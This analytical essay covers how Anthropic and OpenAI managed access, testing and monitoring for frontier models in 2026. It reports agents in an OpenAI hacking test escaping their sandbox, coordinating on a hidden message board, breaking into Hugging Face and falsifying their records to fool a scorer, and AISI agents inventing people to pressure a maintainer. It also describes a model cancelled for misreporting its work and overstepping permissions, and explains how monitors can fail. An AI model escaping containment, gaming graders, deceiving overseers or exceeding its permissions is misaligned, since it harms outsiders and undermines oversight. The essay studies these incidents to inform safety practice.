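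Anthropic expects such gaps and allows for them with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches only harmless material. Suppose a classifier rates requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and real harm begins at 70. If it blocks everything above 40, a trick that makes requests look 20 points safer lets through requests that would otherwise be rated up to 60, which is still below the level of real harm. The drawback is that the classifier also blocks honest users' harmless requests between 40 and 70.

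This is the company's own account of a dispute in which it had a lot to lose, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The comparison with weaker models is fairly strong evidence because other people can repeat it. But it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it can't rule out that a refined version of the technique would have reached something more dangerous.

Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also causes more interruptions to ordinary programming work. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online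 after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. The government approved it for a group of US organisations on 26 June, presumably because it knew who they were and what they would do with the model. Knowing the users can make up for weaker filters. The suspension also showed that conditions of access depend on what a developer can enforce. Anthropic could check whether an organisation belonged to Glasswing but not whether a customer was a US citizen, so a ban on some users cut off all of them.

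### The 5.1 versions

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Fable 5.1 lets all customers look for flaws in source code but still blocks riskier work such as building attacks. Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned to open a similar programme for security specialists soon afterwards.

A third way to benefit from the model is through Claude Security, a product for all of Anthropic's Enterprise customers. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, which a person reviews. The customer gets useful work from the less restricted model but can't give it instructions directly. This may be the most useful part of the case for a company like our imagined one, because it limits what the model is used for as well as who uses it.

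In April, only selected partners could use Mythos Preview to search for flaws. Less than five months later, anyone could do much of that work with a stronger model. Whether this was safe depends partly on how many flaws the partners had repaired by then and how well the classifiers can distinguish finding a flaw from exploiting it.

### Who had access first

The sequence supports the view that a developer can match access to its safeguards. In the earlier notation, Anthropic kept the capability *c* roughly constant and changed the stage *s* and its practice *p*. A model could be too risky for the public in one configuration and acceptable in another, so Anthropic didn't have to choose between selling full access and selling none. When the government objected, the company could withdraw access within hours.

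The objection is that Anthropic had already been using the strongest version widely inside the company for six weeks when it published the first system card. thezvi considers the decision to allow internal use potentially the most important one, because using a badly misaligned future model inside the company could already be fatal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes extensive use in research, model training and security, often without frequent human involvement. It finds that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company worries about, such as tampering with safety research or with the training data of later models. Anthropic rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and concluded that this standard of care would be insufficient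 for more capable models.

Both views are right, because they concern different dangers. Anthropic gave access first to its own staff, then to vetted partners, then to the public, in order of how far it trusted them. That order is sensible for preventing misuse. But honest users are much less protection against the model's own conduct, where the danger depends mostly on what the model can access. Inside Anthropic, it could access the code and systems the company uses to build its next models, so the first stage was in some ways the least cautious about the model's conduct, even though it was the most cautious about misuse.

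In Anthropic's defence, somebody has to use a model first, and the company changed its training in response to what went wrong, so partners and customers received a better-behaved model. Anthropic also disclosed the incidents in detail, but outsiders learned of them too late to question the decision. Such delays are one reason some laws now cover reporting on internal models. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more realistic tests. It could also widen internal access in steps too, starting with work in which the model has no passwords and can't delete anything important.

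By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during hacking tests. Restrictions on customers could not have prevented those incidents, because the models were still with testers.

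## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face during testing

In the best-documented of these incidents, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own test until a week after it ended.

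### From the first warnings to the discovery

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a research model that it never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service, and they escaped the test environment through that service.

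The first warnings came in May, when agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on the shared service and found a way to reach the internet through it. One internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and closed the route they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July.

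By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The research model ran roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

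On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and several previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on dozens of the company's servers. They also copied some private data and code.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's network started a separate investigation, which turned up Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

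### What the agents were after

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that they did so mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Many of them could not do this, because some tasks can't be solved that way. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check which flaw they had used, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without attacking anyone.

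The agents' motive was narrow. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Wijk and colleagues read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem, and found agents stating that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in anyway because they thought it would help the group. These records don't support Fortune's suggestion that the models may not have considered the work cheating. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part, though a few agents refused and left.

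OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove non-public information from the published account. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. Still, the finding about motive seems fairly reliable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) now says that many agents kept attacking days after they had the correct flag, which makes little sense if they only wanted answers. At best, this partly confirms the finding, because OpenAI's review drew on the outside investigation.

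### What the test took away

To measure capability, OpenAI did what testers often do and switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking. It also gave some agents much larger token budgets than its products allow, and the longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. The tasks were very hard.

All three choices follow the usual advice for capability elicitation. Together they produced persistent agents with a lot of computing power, no restrictions on their hacking skills and, in many cases, no honest way to finish their task. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

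The case also shows the difference between development and release. Customers and testers were using GPT-5.6 Sol at the same time, but with very different protections. In the earlier invented example, testing was safer than release because a second barrier separated the model from the outside world. Here, OpenAI relied on that kind of barrier instead of the product's protections, and the barrier failed.

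### Would the product's safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, "based on retrospective testing", the company believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. The technical report, published six days earlier, claims only that they would have detected it. OpenAI has described results for four protections.

| Protection | What OpenAI found afterwards | Limits of the evidence |
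|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | They would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe | They would also have blocked the work the test was meant to measure |
| The product's standing instructions and harness | Attempts to break into infrastructure can fall to under 1 per cent of their usual rate | Preliminary experiments |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions | It would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run examined | Preliminary experiments, and a mode that OpenAI only recommends to customers |
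| Monitoring of chains of thought | It would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | This is the system in use after the incident, improved with hindsight |

The last row concerns a later system, so it doesn't support the claim. The first row supports it strongly but reveals little about the model. ExploitGym tasks require working attacks, which the filters exist to block. With the filters on, most agents would probably have made no progress on their assigned task, let alone against Hugging Face.

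It would be more useful to know whether the safeguards stop similar conduct when it starts from a harmless request. Something like this had already happened on 8 May, when an agent working on a spreadsheet in a training run couldn't open some linked files and tried to break into the shared service to reach them. A filter that screens requests would not have flagged the spreadsheet task, so a safeguard would have had to catch the break-in attempt itself. Auto-review is designed for this, but the published results come from runs in the Hugging Face incident, where the hacking was unusually blatant.

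Flagging an action also doesn't prevent it. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the agents on 27 June, and the run continued. A product filter that blocks actions automatically is better than an alert that somebody has to act on, but the report mostly describes what the safeguards would have flagged.

The number of agents matters too. If the product's instructions had cut the rate of attacks to 1 per cent, about 7 agents would have attacked instead of 700. Seven could have been enough, since one agent found the credentials and passed them on to all the rest. But so few agents might never have found one another, and much of what the group achieved depended on sharing discoveries. An experiment that tests agents separately can't show whether seven would have been enough.

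Wijk and colleagues did not examine the safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope, but they thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. On this evidence, the safeguards would probably have stopped this particular attack, but this is not certain, because OpenAI calls its results preliminary and no outsider has checked them.

### Safe to release, unsafe to test

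If OpenAI is right, a model can be safe to deploy but unsafe to test. In Carlsmith's terms, a company's safety range may extend further for release than for testing. This is contrary to the usual assumption that risk grows as a model moves from testing to internal use and then to public release.

The idea fits GPT-5.6 Sol best because it was in both situations. It fits the research model less well. That model drove most of the attack, but OpenAI never planned to release it, so nobody had to show it would be safe behind the product's safeguards.

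In practice, a shorter safe range for testing also limits what a company can release. Suppose our imagined company could safely release a model at 8 on the scale of capability but can safely test only up to 6. To justify releasing the model at 8, it has to know what the model can do if someone gets past the safeguards. It can't safely find out, because that would require testing the model with the safeguards off.

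The company also cannot treat a dangerous test as irrelevant to customers. OpenAI later built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets placed around them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests. The released product's safety therefore depends heavily on the safeguards around the model. Anyone who stole the weights, or found a reliable way past the filters, would have something close to the model that OpenAI's testers had.

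### Other incidents in testing

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models attacked simulated networks. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting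 harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures suggest a real difference between the models, but the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts an earlier agent left behind.

AISI's test also had mistakes. In some runs, incorrect instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents misbehaved even in runs where they had what they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need that instruction.

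The agents at OpenAI reached the outside world by breaking through isolation that the company had intended to hold, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. That choice had been reasonable for weaker models, but AISI admits that it didn't reconsider it quickly enough. The OpenAI case is more worrying about capability, because only those agents defeated a serious attempt to contain them. The AISI case is perhaps more worrying about conduct, because the agents there set out to deceive particular people.

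### Can testers have both?

Evaluators who restrict an agent too much underestimate what it can do, and a company may then release something more dangerous than it realises. But with too few restrictions, the agent may do the damage during testing that the test was supposed to help prevent.

One reply is that careful isolation removes most of this conflict. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI was unnecessary for the measurement. The agents didn't need a service that let them read one another's notes. OpenAI already had software that monitored chains of thought in many of its training runs but had not applied it to these evaluations. Monitoring the agents without intervening would not have lowered their scores. AISI could have supplied the tools its agents needed without giving them access to the whole internet, and says it already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations.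 Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* similarly blames the combination of internet access and reliance on prompts to keep agents in bounds.

Poor isolation also makes the test score unreliable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, can't be attacked through the intended flaw. But OpenAI's models had failed to produce a correct answer on only 198 tasks. Either the estimate is too high, or at some point models got the right flag for at least 70 tasks in a way the test didn't intend. OpenAI's scorer wouldn't have detected this. A company learns less about its model from such a score than from a lower one on a sealed test with solvable tasks.

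A weakness of this reply is that OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents, and says it had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, and a hacking test measures the ability to find such flaws. Testers need to know how capable the model is to choose a strong enough sandbox, but they are running the test to find that out.

Better engineering reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's new rules put separate layers of isolation around risky work, so that one failure shouldn't breach the isolation. Suppose each of two barriers has a 1 in 20 chance of failing during a test. If they are independent, both fail in 1 test out of 400. If both depend on the same service, the figure may be close to 1 in 20. Testers can also start with small budgets under the strictest isolation and relax one condition at a time, so they learn something about the model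 before they have to rely on a weaker barrier. This takes time that a company near a launch date may not want to spend.

Monitoring helps because it doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which flaw the agents will find. OpenAI now requires it for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. This rule addresses what happened on 27 June, when the response to a working alert failed. Monitoring also depends on agents continuing to reveal their plans in their chains of thought. In about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified some of their recorded actions to mislead the scorer. Those agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, but a later model might disguise it.

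Two of the other remedies create a milder version of the same conflict. OpenAI is training its models to stop and report when a task seems broken or impossible, and AISI is adding checks that tasks are solvable. Both would remove much of the pressure that drove agents to cheat. But a model trained to stop may give up on a task it could have solved, and its score would then be too low. Testers also can't always tell an impossible task from a very hard one, and a new model is most likely to show a new ability on the very hard ones. They would have to read the records of abandoned tasks, as METR's guidelines recommend for other failures, and decide whether the model had reached its limit.

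Keeping agents apart also limits what a test can reveal. Wijk and colleagues found that the group of agents reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. ExploitGym was designed to test agents one at a time, so even a perfectly contained run would not have revealed this. To learn what a thousand cooperating agents can do, a company will have to let them cooperate, and it will need a stronger container than it would for one agent.

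Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, concludes that testing should continue in more carefully controlled environments, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. That seems right, since the alternative is to release models whose abilities nobody has measured. METR wants independent researchers to trace such incidents to their causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder notes that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

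An investigation of that kind would have to start before July. During the research model's earlier training runs, agents could already use the message board and reach the internet, and OpenAI found that some of them had earned rewards by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. Better isolation of the July test might have protected Hugging Face, but the model had already learned to probe such systems by then.

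## OpenAI's Astra: safeguards for training and for release

In August 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to officially reach Critical, the higher of two capability levels in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical one could create unprecedented ways of causing it. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack, had reached only High.

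At both levels, the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In the earlier notation, a High rating requires the risk to be below the tolerance *t* at deployment, and a Critical rating requires this at every stage. Deciding what is sufficient takes judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

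### What made Astra Critical

In hacking, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and build zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack through a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about, and a hardened system is one with extra protection against attack. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

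The strongest published evidence is OpenAI's report that, in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown (zero-day) flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. One attack let Astra run commands on the computer outside the browser, and another gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have included the test material. The company therefore collected 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded on these much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the maintainers.

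One browser and one operating system fall short of the "many" systems in the condition, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how much guidance the experts gave. The published evidence therefore gives better support for the kind of ability the condition describes than for the range of systems it requires. This matters less than it would for a claim that a model was safe, because a mistaken Critical rating mostly leads to unnecessary safeguards.

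### The August pauses

OpenAI acted before it had this evidence. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that OpenAI "cannot rule out" a Critical level for Astra. The company started testing the model in more isolated environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

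Some of the other pauses that summer were a response to the Hugging Face attack. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. The largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August.

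During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, partly to gather evidence about the models' behaviour before it started the largest run. It also moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, so the pause delayed that work less than the rest. This seems the right order, though the smaller runs also carried some risk.

On 1 September, only 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged in the same announcement that its safeguards were sufficient for release. By then, Astra had presumably gained much of its hacking ability in training runs that began under weaker protections. OpenAI concedes that its earlier monitoring didn't cover all training and use of models with tools.

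Safeguards triggered by a test during development can't cover the training that came before the test. Suppose our imagined company tests its model every month and the model becomes Critical the day after a test. The company will train and use a Critical model for a month under the safeguards for a High one. Acting when the company "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical is more cautious than waiting for proof, but it still depends on testing a model that already exists.

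### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depended partly on its own tests of refusals, in which testers used jailbreaks to try to get forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse similar ones. OpenAI also puts filters around the model, looks for abuse across conversations and makes the model refuse more from accounts it considers risky. The product's safety depends on all these safeguards, and the refusal rate measures only one of them.

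OpenAI also tested the models' own conduct in the simulation it built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. The safeguards only recorded what happened, so the difference came from the models. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't tell how far above zero Astra's true rate might be. If there were 100 independent tests, for example, a true rate of up to about 3 per cent would still be plausible.

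The zero may also be partly due to how closely the simulation resembled the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had been working to prevent from recurring. It is weaker evidence about how Astra would behave in situations less like that attack.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that such tests are proxies for real use and warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI found that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so OpenAI considers the tests useful for comparing models even if the exact rates are unreliable.

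OpenAI also says that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. Small detectors inspect Astra's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems, which examine its reasoning and actions.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring uses about 20 per cent of compute, but OpenAI's figure covers only the computing used to run the monitored models and excludes the computing used to adjust weights. If our company uses 100 units of computing to run models and monitors 60 of them, monitoring takes about 12 units. The figure is an estimate that varies widely between kinds of work, and it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the monitoring catches. The computing required is a reason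 a company in a hurry might be tempted to monitor less.

### Legitimate work that the safeguards stop

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it initially reserved the most advanced hacking work for a small group of testers. A programme called Daybreak Blue would later give more defenders access. Everyone else got a model that refuses such work, with a monitor that can interrupt it.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a user may be able to review the action and continue. If another company's software uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. The interruptions can also affect long-running agents and work with no obvious connection to hacking.

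False alarms would interrupt long tasks more often than short ones. Suppose the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each hour of an agent's work. The chance of at least one interruption is then 1 per cent for a one-hour task and 18 per cent for a 20-hour task. Long tasks are also where a capable agent could save people the most time.

In Carlsmith's terms, OpenAI gave up some of the benefits of Astra to make it safer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the limits will keep some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses in their systems as AI-assisted attacks increase. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, replied that without safeguards the same abilities could make attackers more effective. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how quickly defenders can get access. A hospital that waits six months for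 Daybreak Blue gets no protection from the model during that time, while attackers may be using another model.

OpenAI says the safeguards cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and it plans to adjust them. This could make Astra more useful with little loss of safety if the company removes only false alarms. But its 1 September judgement applied to the safeguards as they were then, so each relaxation needs its own evidence.

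### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models, and later disclosed that the pause lasted 11 days.

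Detection had improved much since July, when OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own test. Isolation had not improved as much. The breach came 23 days after OpenAI judged its new security requirements good enough to restart its largest run.

OpenAI has since described a central control that can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. In September, a person took about 18 minutes to start looking at the alert, so noticing a problem and deciding what to do now take much longer than stopping the model. A fast hacking agent could do considerable damage in 18 minutes, which is one reason for OpenAI's monitors to stop some actions automatically, even though that also interrupts legitimate work.

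### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, because it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused.

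On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Within a month, it built a version of the same model that behaved worse. A developer can't assume that a later version will behave as well as an earlier one, so it has to repeat the tests and rewrite the safety case for each version.

The reasons for holding the model back also concerned its propensities, not its capabilities. The 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement capabilities, but lists the undermining of safeguards only as a subject for research. Like Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI seems to have held back a model because of a danger that its own thresholds didn't clearly cover. OpenAI could perhaps have reached the same decision under the framework by arguing that poor alignment weakened its safeguards against hacking, but the published reasons don't depend on that argument.

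The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will cancel a release, but not very strong evidence that it would cancel one that would sell well, because a model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Anthropic's choice about Mythos Preview was probably harder, since that model was dangerous largely because it was so good at its work.

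In the toy model's terms, OpenAI had moved its capability frontier for development but not for release. It kept the base model, hoping to train it further with reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. By early December, it had published system cards for GPT-6.2, which describe tests of whether models mislead users about obstacles or exceed their permissions. These behaviors are close to the two faults it had found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

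### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run should continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these to become full safety cases but calls that an "aspirational north star", because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

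OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By contrast, the safety cases that Clymer and colleagues proposed were mainly for deployment.

As a first technical safeguard, developers should check their training data for tasks that a model can cheat on, and adjust the automatic graders so that cheating lowers the model's reward. The graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, a model might earn more reward by keeping suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, and monitors would lose a useful source of warnings. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which they will halt further training.

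To test containment, the guidelines recommend having partially trained versions of the model attack the barriers meant to hold later versions. This addresses part of the difficulty in the July test, where OpenAI needed to know how capable its agents were before it could choose a strong enough sandbox. An earlier version is a good guide to a later one if ability grows steadily, but a much less reliable one if ability jumps between versions. The guidelines also call for records that nobody, including the agents, can alter.

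IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, explains that the operational part calls for several senior managers to review each safety case, and that each should be able to veto the run. They include the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of training would be held accountable for incidents in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a severe alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The automatic pause would have helped little on 27 June, because staff responded to the alert but decided that the run could continue.

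Another recommendation is to keep track of where a model's outputs go, for example into training data or the grading of other models. If the model is later found to be misaligned, the developer can look for the damage and undo it. Charnock and colleagues had warned about this kind of damage, which continues after the developer switches the model off.

thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up. That seems a sensible change, because a blocked attempt reveals as much about the model's tendencies as a successful one. He would also give vetoes to the board and some technical staff. In the guidelines, people are supposed to write down in advance how the run might go wrong, which resembles the "risk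 case" that Clymer and colleagues wanted from independent experts. But if the company's own employees write it, they may be reluctant to argue against a run that their managers want.

### Different protections at each stage

On 18 November, OpenAI extended the idea beyond training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

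| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines without live internet access | Sandboxes, barriers around the whole network, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Wider internet access, staff messages, code and company infrastructure, as employees allow | Alignment, controls in the surrounding software, real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, controls in the surrounding software, monitoring in most settings |

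The policy depends on how much OpenAI knows about a model at each stage. During training, the company can't yet rely on the model's alignment, so it restricts what the model can reach. Its strongest models repeatedly try to escape from the research environment to test the barriers. Once a model has passed its review, employees need it to work with real code and real messages, so safety depends less on isolation and more on the model's own conduct.

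OpenAI now wants to train all its frontier models without live internet access, so it doesn't have to establish that a model is Critical before isolating it. This partly solves the problem of a rule that takes effect too late. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, supports this emphasis on the early stages, since it finds that risks now emerge during development.

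The review between stages is harder to get right. Reviewers have to predict what the model will do with internet access and the company's own code, but most of their evidence about its alignment comes from a sealed environment. Suppose our company's model has had no chance to contact an outside server in 10,000 test runs. Reviewers would learn that the barriers held, but little about whether the model would contact a server if it could. Simulated servers help, but a capable model might recognise that they are fake. The company could also widen access gradually, monitor the model closely at each step, and treat early internal use as a further test.

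Under OpenAI's policy, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision and the board's committee may oversee it, so a model could apparently move to the next stage without either. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR and three other organisations will soon get access to unreleased models and internal records. METR is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This kind of assessment could test figures like those OpenAI published for Astra, which so far are supported mostly by the company's own statements.

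### The framework that has not yet changed

In August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework* to cover safeguards across training and deployment. In late September, it was still working on a framework for its new practices. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described OpenAI as using the *Preparedness Framework* in mid-November, and no rewritten version appears to have come out by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, is a separate document about legal duties that builds on the older framework.

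OpenAI's stated practice therefore goes further than its main written rules. The framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, while the company's recent posts describe isolation and reviews for frontier models in general. If OpenAI trained its next High model with live internet access, it would depart from its November policy but might not break the framework. Outsiders could object, but their case would be weaker than if the rule were in the framework.

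A proposal from 30 November suggests how the rules might change. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to agree on thresholds that they won't cross without sufficient safeguards. The first would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. High and Critical measure only what a model can do, so a threshold that also measures the developer's ability to monitor it would be closer to what Carlsmith means by a safety range.

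## Models used only inside the company, and the laws that cover them

A threshold that depends on how well a developer can monitor its model would apply even to a model that never left the company. Developers and outside evaluators have organised much of their safety testing around public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that waiting until then is too late.

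Testing before release suits products that mainly endanger the people who buy them, because those products can't harm buyers until they are sold. METR's examples include crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. A powerful model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company, because someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or it might pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR compares such models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which people have to secure long before using them.

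### What release adds to each danger

METR's argument is only as strong as the share of each danger that exists before release.

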